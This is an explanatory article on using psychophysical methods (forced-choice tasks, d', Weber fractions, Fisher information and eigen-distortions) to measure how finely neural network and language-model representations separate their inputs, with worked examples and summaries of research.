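# Measuring the discriminative resolution of neural network representations with behavioural tests

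## What is discriminative resolution, and how does a behavioural test measure it?

An artificial neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Similar inputs usually get similar representations, and a small difference between them may shrink from layer to layer until it no longer affects later layers. The discriminative resolution of a representation is the smallest difference between inputs that it still separates, given a stated noise level and a stated method of reading it out.

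Psychologists have measured the resolution of the human senses from behaviour alone since the nineteenth century. In psychophysics, the field Gustav Fechner founded with an 1860 book, an experimenter presents nearly identical weights, tones or lights many times and counts how often people judge them correctly. The procedure works on anything that takes an input and returns an answer, including a trained network. With a network, the researcher can also record every activation, and so can check an estimate of internal resolution based only on the network's answers.

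### From a tilted line to an answer

Suppose a researcher draws two lines in separate pictures, with line A leaning 20° from the vertical and line B leaning 22°. She gives both pictures to a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and replies in text, and asks which line leans further. The pictures are the stimulus. The model's vision encoder cuts each picture into small patches and computes a vector of activations for every patch. A language model then processes these vectors with the words of the question through dozens of layers. The representation is the vector at whichever layer and position the researcher chooses to study. The readout is whatever turns that vector into a decision. In ordinary use, it consists of all the later layers, which end in a probability for each possible next word. The response is the word the model outputs, "A" or "B".

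The claim that the model distinguishes A from B can mean several things. The weakest is *distinctness*, which means only that the two representations are not identical. Tilting an image by two degrees changes many pixels, so it will almost certainly change some activation in an early layer, even if only in the fifth decimal place. Distinctness is easy to check, but a difference that small may be of no use to anything downstream.

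In a more demanding sense, a representation resolves two lines only if a trained decoder can identify from it which line produced it. The decoder is often a probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the input from frozen activations. The *decoder threshold* is the smallest tilt difference at which the decoder reaches a chosen accuracy.

The claim can also mean that the model's own answers distinguish the lines, so that it picks B reliably more often than chance. The *behavioural threshold* is the smallest difference at which the answers reach the chosen level.

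If the model's choices reliably follow the tilt, the activations must have carried the difference all the way to the output, because the answer has no other source. The difference need not have survived at every position, since a network can route it through some vectors and around others. If the choices don't follow the tilt, the test can't show where the difference was lost, or whether it was lost at all. Representations can differ in ways that a decoder can't exploit, and a decoder can succeed where the model's answers are no better than chance. The inquiry is therefore about how much the answers reveal about whether the representations differ and whether a decoder could separate them.

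An experiment with a real tilted line shows how wide the gap can be. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, used a picture of a short line inside a circle, with a column of 11 dots at the right edge. The line rises at 23.5° from the horizontal, and its continuation would hit the topmost dot. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an openly available vision-language model, which dot the line would hit, its answers were off by an average of 4.22 dots when counting from the top and 5.60 when counting from the bottom. They also used 68 related images to train probes on the model's vision encoder. The probes recovered the line's angle and the target dot with average errors of 2.23° and less than one dot, respectively. They caution that a probe's success establishes that the information is present, but its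 failure does not establish that the information is absent.

Strictly, this is a gap in accuracy, which differs from resolution. A clock that is five minutes slow still shows different times at 3:00 and 3:01. Similarly, a model that always picks a dot too far down could still shift its answer whenever the line tilts a little more. Watanabe and colleagues tested behaviour on a single picture at a single angle, so their data cannot show whether the answers follow the tilt. To measure resolution, an experimenter needs at least two stimuli and a count of how often the observer tells them apart.

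### Forced choice and the psychometric function

Two common ways to collect such counts are the yes/no task and the two-alternative forced-choice task. In a yes/no task, the observer sees one stimulus at a time and answers a question such as "Does this line lean more than 20°?" In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the observer must pick one of two options, one of which is correct. A teaching exercise from Hanover College lets students try both with a dot that appears to the left or right of a fixation mark. Under the traditional instructions, they report whether they saw the dot. Under the forced-choice instructions, they report which side it was on, and guess if they do not know. The forced-choice version has the advantage that every answer is right or wrong, whereas answers to "Did you see it?" depend on how sure each student needs to be before saying yes.

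The experimenter repeats the task at several sizes of difference and plots the proportion of correct answers against the size. The resulting curve, called a *psychometric function*, is usually S-shaped. *Fitting the psychometric function* means describing the curve with four numbers: its position along the horizontal axis, its slope, its floor and its ceiling. In a task with two alternatives, guessing puts the floor at 50%. The ceiling may be slightly below 100% because observers sometimes make mistakes even on easy trials.

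In an invented data set for the tilted lines, a researcher keeps one line near 20°, tilts the other further by a fixed amount, and asks which leans more. She runs 200 pairs at each difference and varies the lines' position, length and thickness so that no two trials use the same pictures.

| Difference in tilt | Correct answers out of 200 | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 108 | 54% |
| 1° | 117 | 58.5% |
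| 2° | 132 | 66% |
| 4° | 160 | 80% |
| 8° | 191 | 95.5% |

A common choice of threshold is 75% correct, halfway between guessing and perfection. In the table, accuracy rises 14 percentage points, from 66% at 2° to 80% at 4°. Reaching 75% takes nine of those points, so linear interpolation puts the threshold at 2 + (9/14) × 2, or about 3.3°. The Hanover exercise finds its thresholds the same way. Researchers more often fit a smooth curve to all the points at once. A cumulative normal curve (the running total of the bell curve) fits these numbers closely and crosses 75% at about 3.2°.

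That figure is the *just-noticeable difference* (JND), the difference between stimuli at which an observer reaches a chosen level of performance. It is a behavioural threshold because it comes from the model's own answers. If the researcher trained a decoder on the activations, tested it on the same 1,000 pairs and marked it in the same way, she would get a decoder threshold, also in degrees of tilt. If the decoder threshold were 0.4° and the behavioural threshold 3.2°, the representation would hold a good deal of detail about tilt that the model does not use in its answers.

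### Measuring sensitivity in units of noise

Percent correct is an awkward measure of sensitivity because it flattens out near 100% and, in yes/no tasks, also depends on how readily the observer says yes. The usual remedy goes back to Fechner's account of why people make mistakes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) illustrates this account with a person holding a 20-gram weight in one hand and an 18-gram weight in the other. On each trial, each weight produces a feeling of heaviness equal to an average value for that weight plus a random error from the nervous system. The 20-gram weight usually feels heavier, but sometimes the errors make the 18-gram weight feel heavier, and the person reports that feeling and is wrong. On this account, the rate of mistakes indicates how far apart the two averages are compared with the noise.

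The distance between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). In a yes/no task the experimenter computes it from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of "yes" answers when the right answer is yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of "yes" answers when the right answer is no:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In the OECS example, a person who has studied a set of faces calls 84% of the studied faces old and 16% of the new faces old. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, d′ is 2.0. A second person with 98% hits and 50% false alarms also has a d′ of 2.0, but gets only 74% of answers correct, compared with the first person's 84%. The difference is due entirely to response bias, a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the evidence.

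In the two-choice task the observer compares two noisy values, so their variances add and the noise grows by a factor of √2. The proportion correct is then

PC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A d′ of 0 gives 50%, and a d′ of 1 gives 76%. Both formulas assume that the noise follows a normal distribution and is equally large for the two stimuli, which an experimenter ought to check against the data.

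The invented table looks simpler after the conversion. From the smallest tilt difference to the largest, d′ comes to 0.14, 0.30, 0.58, 1.19 and 2.40. Each time the difference doubles, d′ roughly doubles as well, and the whole S-shaped curve reduces to one number, about 0.3 units of d′ per degree. (Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the distribution of a noisy representation changes with a small change in the stimulus, extends the same idea to representations with thousands of dimensions.)

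For a network, the gap between the model's scores for "A" and "B" could correspond to felt heaviness. In the invented experiment, that gap would vary from trial to trial because the pictures vary, even if the network adds no randomness. The same formulas apply, but the spread has a different source, so a threshold for a network means little unless the researcher states what varied.

### Weber's law

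A JND belongs to the reference stimulus at which the experimenter measured it. Half a gram is easy to notice on top of a letter and impossible on top of a suitcase. Ernst Weber found a regularity here in the nineteenth century by having people lift pairs of weights. As Macmillan's *Psychophysics* recounts, the JND came to about one thirtieth of the starting weight over a wide range: a typical person could just tell 15 grams from 15.5, and 90 grams from 93. *Weber's law* generalises the pattern. If S is the magnitude of the reference and ΔS the JND, then

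ΔS / S = k

and the constant k is the *Weber fraction*. For the lifted weights it is 0.5/15 or 3/90, about 0.033 in both cases. A small Weber fraction means fine resolution, and since it has no unit it allows comparisons between weights, loudness and numbers.

Weber's law suits quantities with a true zero, such as weight. It fits tilt badly because zero degrees is only a convention about where to start measuring, so a line at 40° does not have "twice as much" tilt as a line at 20°. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the law to language models by asking them which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stands for the larger quantity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, had a Weber fraction of 0.20, so it needed a difference of about 20% to reach threshold. A similar model from Mistral did not produce a Weber fraction in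 the human range on the same task.

### Why the threshold is not a limit

In the invented data, the proportion correct rises smoothly from 54% to 95.5%, with no abrupt change at 75%. The data therefore contain no boundary between differences people notice and differences they miss, although the phrase "just-noticeable difference" suggests one.

Other researchers define the threshold differently and would get different values from the same curve. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, on human depth perception, and *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* both define it as the point where d′ equals 1. For the tilted lines, that corresponds to 76% correct, at about 3.4°. *Flexibility in choosing decision policies in gathering discrete evidence over time*, in which people distinguished faces from cars, uses the 82% correct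 point, which would be 4.4° here.

Some experimenters plot the proportion of "B" answers instead, with negative differences for trials on which A leans further, so that the curve runs from 0 to 100%. *Attentional modulation of contamination sensitivity*, a study of odour mixtures, defines the JND as the distance from the 50% point of such a curve to the 75% point, which is again 3.2°. *A bias in saccadic suppression of shape change* uses the standard deviation of the fitted curve, which gives 4.8°. Liang and Acuna (2019), in *Artificial mental phenomena*, use the distance from the 25% point to the 75% point, which gives 6.4°. The same answers from the same model therefore yield JNDs that differ by up to a factor of two. Anyone comparing a behavioural threshold from one paper with a decoder threshold from another has to check first that both use the same criterion.

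Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, argue that the vocabulary encourages a mistaken belief in a true limit. They surveyed 37 students on a psychology course and 100 online participants, and both groups tended to believe that below some difference people can only guess. Signal detection theory, the framework behind d′, instead predicts that when two stimuli produce overlapping distributions of sensation, any shift between the distributions, however slight, raises accuracy above 50%. In an experiment of their own, Sanford and Halberda briefly showed people two groups of dots and asked which had more. With 50 dots against 51, a difference far below the usual estimates of the JND for number, people were right 51.3% of the time, a small but real departure from chance.

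Earlier studies had reported chance performance on hard comparisons of this kind, and Sanford and Halberda attribute the difference to sample size. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since about 6,000 trials are needed for a score of 51.3% to be two standard errors above 50%. A finding of "no better than chance" always depends on the number of trials as well as on the observer. The first row of the invented table also has too few trials. Its 108 correct answers out of 200 could easily be luck, and a careless reader would conclude that the model cannot distinguish lines half a degree apart. If the true rate is 54%, about 600 trials would be enough to show that it can.

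Real limits exist, but they are much lower. Sanford and Halberda distinguish the JND in behaviour from a physiological JND, below which the body does not register the difference, as with a pound and a pound plus one hydrogen atom. They distinguish both from a JND in consciousness, below which people feel that they are guessing, even if their guesses beat chance. The tilted lines have a limit similar to the physiological one, because two lines whose tilts differ by a millionth of a degree produce exactly the same pixels, and no layer can separate identical inputs. Some psychologists who study recognition memory also still defend models in which a stimulus must pass a threshold before a person can report it.

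### How psychophysics reached the study of neural networks

Liang and Acuna first borrowed the forced-choice task for a different purpose, to detect prejudice in systems too complicated to inspect. They applied it to word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. They blended the vectors for a male and a female word in varying proportions, combined each blend with an occupation such as "electrician", and recorded which gender the system matched it to. The blend at which the answers split evenly showed the direction of the bias, and the steepness of the curve plotting answers against blend showed how sharply defined the bias was. They also noted the practical advantage that embeddings, unlike human subjects, have no memory of earlier trials.

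He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argued that interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs by its internal workings, should adopt methods from neuroscience and cognitive science, including psychophysics. They organised these methods by the vision scientist David Marr's three levels: what a system computes, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the computation. In their view, interpretability researchers had worked mostly on the physical parts and had often looked for the mechanism of a behaviour that nobody had yet described carefully. Psychophysics provides that description, and their example from biology is how people locate sounds. Behavioural work in the 1930s established that listeners rely on the tiny delay between a sound's arrival at each ear, which allowed Lloyd Jeffress to propose in 1948 a specific arrangement of nerve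 cells that would compute the delay.

He and colleagues warn that a behavioural result from one model may not hold for another. They also acknowledge that the order of work is in dispute. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki holds that researchers should first record what neurons do and then ask what that activity is for, because everyday psychological terms can mislead them about what to look for.

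They argue that behaviour can guide where to look for mechanisms. Using it to estimate how finely a representation separates its inputs is a more demanding use, and Cacioli's experiments give an early reason for caution. Cacioli used psychophysics to settle a disagreement over whether language models space numbers evenly or logarithmically, and measured both activations and answers. In both of the main models, the internal spacing was logarithmic for numbers, durations and distances, so the same difference in magnitude separated the representations of small magnitudes more than those of large ones. Yet both models performed at chance when asked which of two durations or distances was greater.

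## How does a representation limit the threshold that behaviour can reach?

A result like Cacioli's is consistent with signal detection theory, because d′ depends on the readout as well as on the representation. The representation sets the highest d′ that any readout can reach, and a particular readout may achieve anything from zero to that maximum.

### The best possible d′

Let s be the stimulus value, such as the tilt of a line in degrees, and let r be the list of activations in a layer on one trial. The average of r over many trials with the same s is f(s). Activations on a single trial deviate from this average, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how large the deviations are and which units deviate together. In most trained networks, the deviations come from varied inputs or from noise that the researcher assumes. If the stimulus changes by a small amount Δs, the average changes by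 f′Δs, where f′ lists the slope of each unit's response.

A linear readout multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. With w for the list of weights, the result is a single number, wᵀr. The change in the stimulus moves the average of this number by wᵀf′Δs, and the variance of the number is wᵀΣw. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives

d′(w) = Δs · |wᵀf′| / √(wᵀΣw)

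Doubling every weight doubles the top and the bottom alike, so only the direction of w matters. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best direction is w = Σ⁻¹f′, which favours units with steep responses and low noise and cancels noise that units share. With these weights, wᵀf′ and wᵀΣw both equal f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′, and therefore

d′(best) = Δs · √(f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′)

*Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015) calls the quantity under the square root the linear Fisher information. It depends only on the representation and its noise.

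For example, suppose a layer has two units, whose average responses increase by 3 and 4 when the stimulus increases by 1. Each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best weights are then (3, 4), which give a shift of 3×3 + 4×4 = 25 and a noise of √(9 + 16) = 5, so d′ is 5. A readout of the first unit alone has a shift of 3 and a noise of 1, so its d′ is 3. A readout with weights (4, −3) has a shift of 4×3 − 3×4 = 0, so its d′ is 0.

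In a two-alternative forced-choice task, 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95, so each threshold is 0.95 divided by the d′ per unit of stimulus difference.

| Weights | d′ per unit of stimulus | Threshold | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.19 | 100% |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.32 | 36% |
| (4, −3) | 0 | none | 0% |

The last column gives the *readout efficiency*, the squared ratio of a readout's d′ to the best possible d′. For the first coordinate alone it is (3/5)², or 36%. The ratio is squared so that efficiency measures the share of the available information that the readout uses. Averaging n independent looks at the same stimulus raises d′ by a factor of √n, so the first-coordinate readout needs 1/0.36, or about 2.8, looks to match the best readout's d′ from a single look.

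Correlated noise changes these figures even if each unit is as noisy as before. If the two coordinates have a noise correlation of 0.5, the best d′ falls from 5 to about 4.2, because noise that pushes both coordinates up together resembles a real increase in the stimulus. With a correlation of −0.5, the best d′ rises to about 7.0. The first-coordinate readout has a d′ of 3 in both cases, so its efficiency is 52% in the first and 18% in the second. Calculating efficiency therefore requires information about the noise as well as the average activations.

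The most damaging noise lies exactly along f′. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) explains why a brain cannot avoid it. Noise that enters at the senses travels along the same pathway as the signal and reaches every later neuron. If this noise component has variance ε, the Fisher information cannot exceed 1/ε, however many neurons the cortex has.

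### What a linear readout misses

The full *Fisher information*, usually written J, reflects every way the distribution of r changes with the stimulus, including changes that don't affect its mean. If the noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, J equals the linear Fisher information, f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′, and the best d′ is Δs√J. Otherwise, J can be larger than f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model neuron that detects edges. An edge may be dark on the left and light on the right or the other way round, and reversing it reverses the sign of the neuron's response. If both kinds are equally common, the responses cancel and the average is the same at every orientation, so a linear readout of this neuron provides no information about orientation. But the response is large, whether positive or negative, when the edge matches the neuron's preferred orientation, so a readout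 that squares the response first can recover information about orientation. Faces present the same problem on a larger scale. Kanitscheider and colleagues point out that the first visual area of the cortex carries information about faces, but extracting it takes elaborate non-linear processing. The entry "none" in the table therefore applies to one set of weights, and even the best linear d′ may understate what a representation contains.

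The best d′ is hard to estimate from data. Inserting the measured averages and covariances directly into f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′ overestimates the information, because measurement errors get squared and count as signal. Training a decoder on some trials and testing it on others underestimates it, because limited training data leave the decoder with imperfect weights. Kanitscheider and colleagues derived a correction for the direct formula and tested both methods on 50 simulated neurons. With 250 trials per stimulus, the corrected formula came within 11% of the true value, while the decoder came within 24% and needed 1,000 trials to do as well as the formula.

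Researchers can also express Fisher information as a threshold in the units of the stimulus. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports, from recordings in mice, that an ideal observer of the recorded neurons could tell two directions of motion apart with 80% accuracy if they differed by about 15.2°.

### The bound for a whole image

An image has thousands of pixels, and an experimenter can distort it in endlessly many ways. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, use a version of the bound that covers all of them:

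T(u; x) ≥ β √(uᵀ J⁻¹ u)

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values. The vector u has length 1 and gives the direction of the distortion, which is the pattern of changes across the pixels. The threshold T is the amount of that pattern an observer needs to tell the distorted image from the original. J is the Fisher information at x, now a matrix with a row and a column for every pixel. The factor β depends on the noise in the representation and on the experimental conditions. With a single stimulus dimension, the bound reduces to β/√J. In the two-unit example, J is 25 and β is 0.95, so the bound is again 0.19.

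The bound uses the inverse of J because the inverse of the linear Fisher information matrix is the smallest error covariance that an unbiased linear estimator of the stimulus can have near a given value (*The Sign Rule and Beyond*). It therefore suits an observer who has to estimate the whole image without knowing which distortion to expect. An observer who knows the pattern in advance can sometimes do better, with a threshold of β/√(uᵀJu). For example, suppose an image has two pixels and J is diagonal with entries 25 and 1. For a distortion that changes both pixels equally, the bound is 0.72β, but the informed observer needs only 0.28β. The two expressions agree for a distortion of either pixel alone, because each is an eigenvector of J, a direction that multiplication by J stretches without turning. Berardino and colleagues tested only eigenvectors, so the distinction does not affect their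 results.

J also differs from one stimulus to the next, so a threshold predicted for one image may not hold for another. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) shows this in a small network trained to sort points on a plane into three overlapping categories. Along a path from one category to another, the Fisher information of the network's internal code was greatest at the boundary.

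### Why success is more informative than failure

If a model's choices depend on a line's tilt, its activations must contain information about the tilt. By the *data-processing inequality*, if a stimulus can influence an answer only through the representation r, the answer cannot contain more information about the stimulus than r does. For example, if a model distinguishes two lines 4° apart with a d′ of 2, its representation must allow a d′ of at least 2. Yang and colleagues describe the brain as a chain of this kind, running from the stimulus to the recorded neurons, then to downstream neurons, and finally to the animal's estimate.

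Failing a behavioural test does not show that the representation lacks the information, because even the representation in the worked example would produce chance performance if the later layers read it along (4, −3). A behavioural threshold of 3.2° therefore means that the best readout of the representation has a threshold of 3.2° or less. Measuring how much less requires recordings as well as behavioural answers. Yang and colleagues used both to estimate the readout efficiency of two monkeys at 96% and 75%.

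The inequality concerns total information, but a researcher's decoder usually extracts only part of it. Dekel (2017), in *Human Perception in Computer Vision*, measured how much single units in image-recognition networks revealed about several visual discriminations. The amount grew gradually from early to late layers, although the total information across all units cannot grow. Later layers make the information easier to use. So a linear decoder on an early layer can have a worse threshold than the model's own answers without contradicting the inequality.

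The inequality also requires that everything the answer depends on pass through r. A complete layer of a simple feed-forward network meets this condition because the next layer has no other input, but a handful of units from that layer does not. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when a neuron's activity correlates with an animal's choices, since the brain may be decoding other neurons that fluctuate along with the recorded one.

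In transformers, the networks behind current language models, information can bypass a recording site by many more routes. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token (a piece of a word or a patch of an image), and its attention mechanism moves information between positions at every layer. A researcher who records only the vector for the last word of the question at layer 10 may find no trace of the tilt, but the tilt may still be present in the vectors for the image patches, and attention may move it to the last word at layer 20. Each block also adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so information can bypass any one block.

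The residual stream across all positions after a given layer normally satisfies the condition. The condition fails in vision-language models that feed image features into several layers of the language model, because part of the image then enters after the recording site. If the model writes out reasoning before it answers, the researcher has to include the positions of those words too.

If a model discriminates tilt with a d′ of 2, but the best possible readout of the recorded vector has a d′ of only 0.5, some of the information behind the model's answers must have bypassed that vector. In practice the researcher has only a trained decoder, which may miss information the vector contains, so an intervention is more convincing. She can overwrite the vector with the same fixed values on every trial and repeat the behavioural test. If the choices still depend on the tilt, information about it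 reached the answer by another route. If they no longer do, the vector may have carried that information, or the overwriting may have disrupted the model in some other way.

### From a Jacobian to predicted thresholds

A network's *Jacobian* is the table of derivatives that records how much each activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. Together with an assumption about noise, it yields a prediction for the threshold of any small distortion. Berardino and colleagues assume independent Gaussian noise of equal size in every unit, in which case

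J = FᵀF

where F is the Jacobian. The prediction depends on this assumption. Multiplying every activation in a layer by two would quadruple J, although the next layer could undo the change simply by halving its weights. For this reason they compare thresholds within a layer as ratios, from which the unknown factor β drops out.

J is too big to store for a realistic image, since even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels would need 100 million entries. Berardino and colleagues therefore compute only the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which they call *eigen-distortions*. They start with random noise, then repeatedly multiply it by J and rescale it to length 1 until it stops changing. This produces the distortion that the model predicts to be most noticeable, and a variant of the procedure produces the least noticeable one. The predicted threshold along an eigenvector is β/√λ,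 where λ is its eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, an observer who matches the model should have a threshold ten times higher for the least noticeable distortion than for the most noticeable one.

They then tested the predictions on human observers. On each trial, a person saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. The experiment used six photographs and 120 trials per distortion, and set the threshold at 75% correct. A model scored well if people had a much higher threshold for its "least noticeable" distortion than for its "most noticeable" one.

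The first experiment tested ten observers on distortions from six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. The early layers matched human sensitivity better than the deep ones. The "most noticeable" distortions were easier for people to see when they came from deeper layers, but so, generally, were the "least noticeable" ones. Deep layers were therefore nearly insensitive to some changes that people saw easily. Berardino and colleagues suggest that VGG16 may have learned to ignore too much, or that its architecture discards some changes.

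The second experiment, with 19 observers, compared models fitted to a database of human ratings of distorted images. One was a general-purpose network with 436,908 parameters, and another was a 12-parameter model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex. They did about equally well on held-out images from the database, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.82 between predicted and actual ratings, but the 12-parameter model did far better on the eigen-distortions. A simplified version of it also beat the large network on the eigen-distortions, despite a correlation of 0.74 on the held-out images. The successful models all included gain control, which scales a response by the brightness or contrast of its surroundings.

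Dekel found closer agreement with a different test, which used the average change in a network's activations when random noise was added to an image to predict human thresholds for that noise. Across 1,080 overlapping images, this measure explained about 60% of the variation in thresholds for VGG-19, a relative of VGG16, compared with 84% when one person's thresholds were used to predict another's. Middle layers predicted best. The two results are compatible because a network can predict how well people see noise in different images and still be wrong about which distortions they fail to see. Dekel kept the type of distortion fixed and varied the image, whereas Berardino and colleagues searched for the distortions of each image that were most likely to expose a mismatch.

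### Choosing distortions that separate models

Two models may agree on their most and least noticeable distortions and disagree about everything in between. Zhou, Chun and colleagues, in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions* (2023), therefore compare the models' full *metric tensors*. A metric tensor is a matrix that gives the predicted sensitivity to every small distortion of an image. For a model with noise covariance Σ they use

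M = FᵀΣ⁻¹F

which is the multidimensional form of f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′. They estimate that measuring the corresponding human matrix for one image of 100 by 100 pixels would take on the order of 10,000 hours per person. Instead, they compute the two distortions on which a pair of models disagree most. The observer sees the original with both distorted versions and judges which change is more obvious. One such judgement favours one model over the other for that image.

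Including Σ matters because representations that differ only in their noise can predict very different thresholds. Zhou and colleagues constructed two such representations, with identical average responses, and standard measures of similarity rated them as nearly the same. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) provides some further support, using recordings from visual cortex to test whether such summaries could identify the brain area that a set of responses came from. In one group of recordings, a summary that included the noise was right 45.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for a version without the noise and 28.8% for CKA, a widely used measure of similarity between activations. In another group, CKA was slightly more accurate than the summary with noise, at 48.3% against 46.6%, so the advantage over CKA is not general.

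Zhou and colleagues first applied their method to human colour data that David MacAdam had collected in the 1940s, with about 25,000 trials per observer. They compared two models of the eye's colour receptors that differed only in their noise. One predicted the wrong shape for the pattern of thresholds among greens and yellows, and the other did so among purples and reds. A model that combined both kinds of noise fitted MacAdam's measurements better than either. Zhou and colleagues calculate that 25 trials, lasting about three minutes in total, would be enough to choose between the two original models for a new observer.

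They also ran a new experiment with two autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, using images of handwritten digits. The two reproduced the digits about equally well, but one was trained with a penalty favouring sparse weights and the other with a penalty favouring smooth weights. Two participants judged distortions of 200 digits, and their choices favoured the sparse network on 78% and 80% of the images. With only two participants, the experiment demonstrates the method more than it establishes anything about people in general.

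Comparing models in pairs takes more distortions as the number of models grows. Ten models form 45 pairs and would need 90 distortions per image. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) uses only two per image, whatever the number of models. For each model, the method takes the ratio of the model's sensitivities to the two distortions, and it chooses the pair for which the logarithm of this ratio varies most across the models. These *principal distortions* showed that, of two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured parts of a picture and ResNet50 to changes in smooth parts. The difference remained after retraining on images with altered textures. When the set included networks trained to resist adversarial examples (small changes designed to cause errors), the principal distortions separated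 the networks by training instead of architecture.

Feather and colleagues did not measure human thresholds for these distortions. They inspected some of the images for the models of early vision by eye, and judged that the full model of the lateral geniculate nucleus and its simplest version came closest to human sensitivity. They also caution that a Jacobian describes a network only very close to a given image. This is a particular concern for the least noticeable distortions, because they may have to be made very large before anyone sees a change, and the approximation may no longer hold at that size.

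In all the perceptual experiments described here, a person made the judgements and the networks only supplied predictions. The results therefore help assess how well a network's layers model human vision, but they don't show how finely the network itself can discriminate, since its later layers may use a representation quite differently from a human visual system. For example, VGG16's deep layers predicted human thresholds poorly, but this is not evidence that VGG16 uses those layers poorly. Adversarial examples show how much human and network sensitivity can differ, since changes that people cannot see cause some networks to misclassify an image.

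To test a network's own resolution, a researcher would have to give it the original and distorted images, find its threshold from its outputs, and compare that threshold with the one its Jacobian predicts. Feather and colleagues did a small part of this. They checked how the principal distortions affected the classifications of AlexNet and ResNet50, and found that the two networks responded differently.

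## Does a network that computes without noise have a finite resolution?

The thresholds in the two-unit example all came from dividing a signal by noise. Most trained networks add no noise before the output stage, so the same picture produces the same activations every time. Cutting the noise in that example from 1 to 0.001 would lower the best threshold from 0.19 to 0.00019, and removing it would lower the threshold to zero. A decoder with unlimited precision could then separate any two inputs whose activations differ at all, so discriminative resolution would be the same as distinctness.

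### Do different inputs always get different representations?

Some components of a network erase differences between inputs. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative number with zero, so a unit that uses it gives the same output for −1 and −5. Yet Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, almost never gives two different prompts the same representation. The representation here is the final layer's vector for the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one. In the title, "injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.

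In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their representations as a function of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This function is *real-analytic*, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, the network only has to pass the last token's embedding (its vector on entry) through to the end. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position.

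Training starts from random weights, usually drawn from a Gaussian or uniform distribution, and such a draw has zero probability of landing on a set of measure zero. Since the vocabulary and the prompt length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so with probability one the initial weights produce no collision for any pair.

The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps. Each step of gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the new weights as a smooth function of the current ones. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this function can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it to zero volume.

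The theorem requires real-analytic activation functions and training step sizes between 0 and 1. ReLU does not qualify, but all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use functions that do. Someone could also construct a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Rounding is a more practical concern. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that computers store weights with limited precision, so the weights lie on a finite grid, where the argument about volume does not strictly hold. The theorem also does not cover the tilted lines, because extending it to vision transformers is still an open problem.

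Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about five billion in total. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. For two smaller models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Most of the closest pairs they inspected by eye were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

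### Why distinct representations may not be usable

The theorem guarantees a distance greater than zero but sets no minimum. A network would still be injective if it shrank the effect of every word except the last by a factor of a billion. Even a large difference may be hard to use. For example, two different messages encrypted with the same key always produce different files, but someone without the key can't read either of them.

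Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that uses every difference. Given the vectors at all positions in one layer, it recovers the prompt one token at a time, starting from the beginning. At each position, it runs the network on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. In tests on GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. The vectors therefore contained enough information to identify the prompts, but the algorithm used a complete copy of the network and a search through its vocabulary to extract it. A network's own later layers must produce an answer in a single pass, without such a search.

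Another of their tests shows how little of this information may appear in behaviour. They took 10,000 random passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. The predicted next word was always "dog", but the final vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were all at least 6.2 apart.

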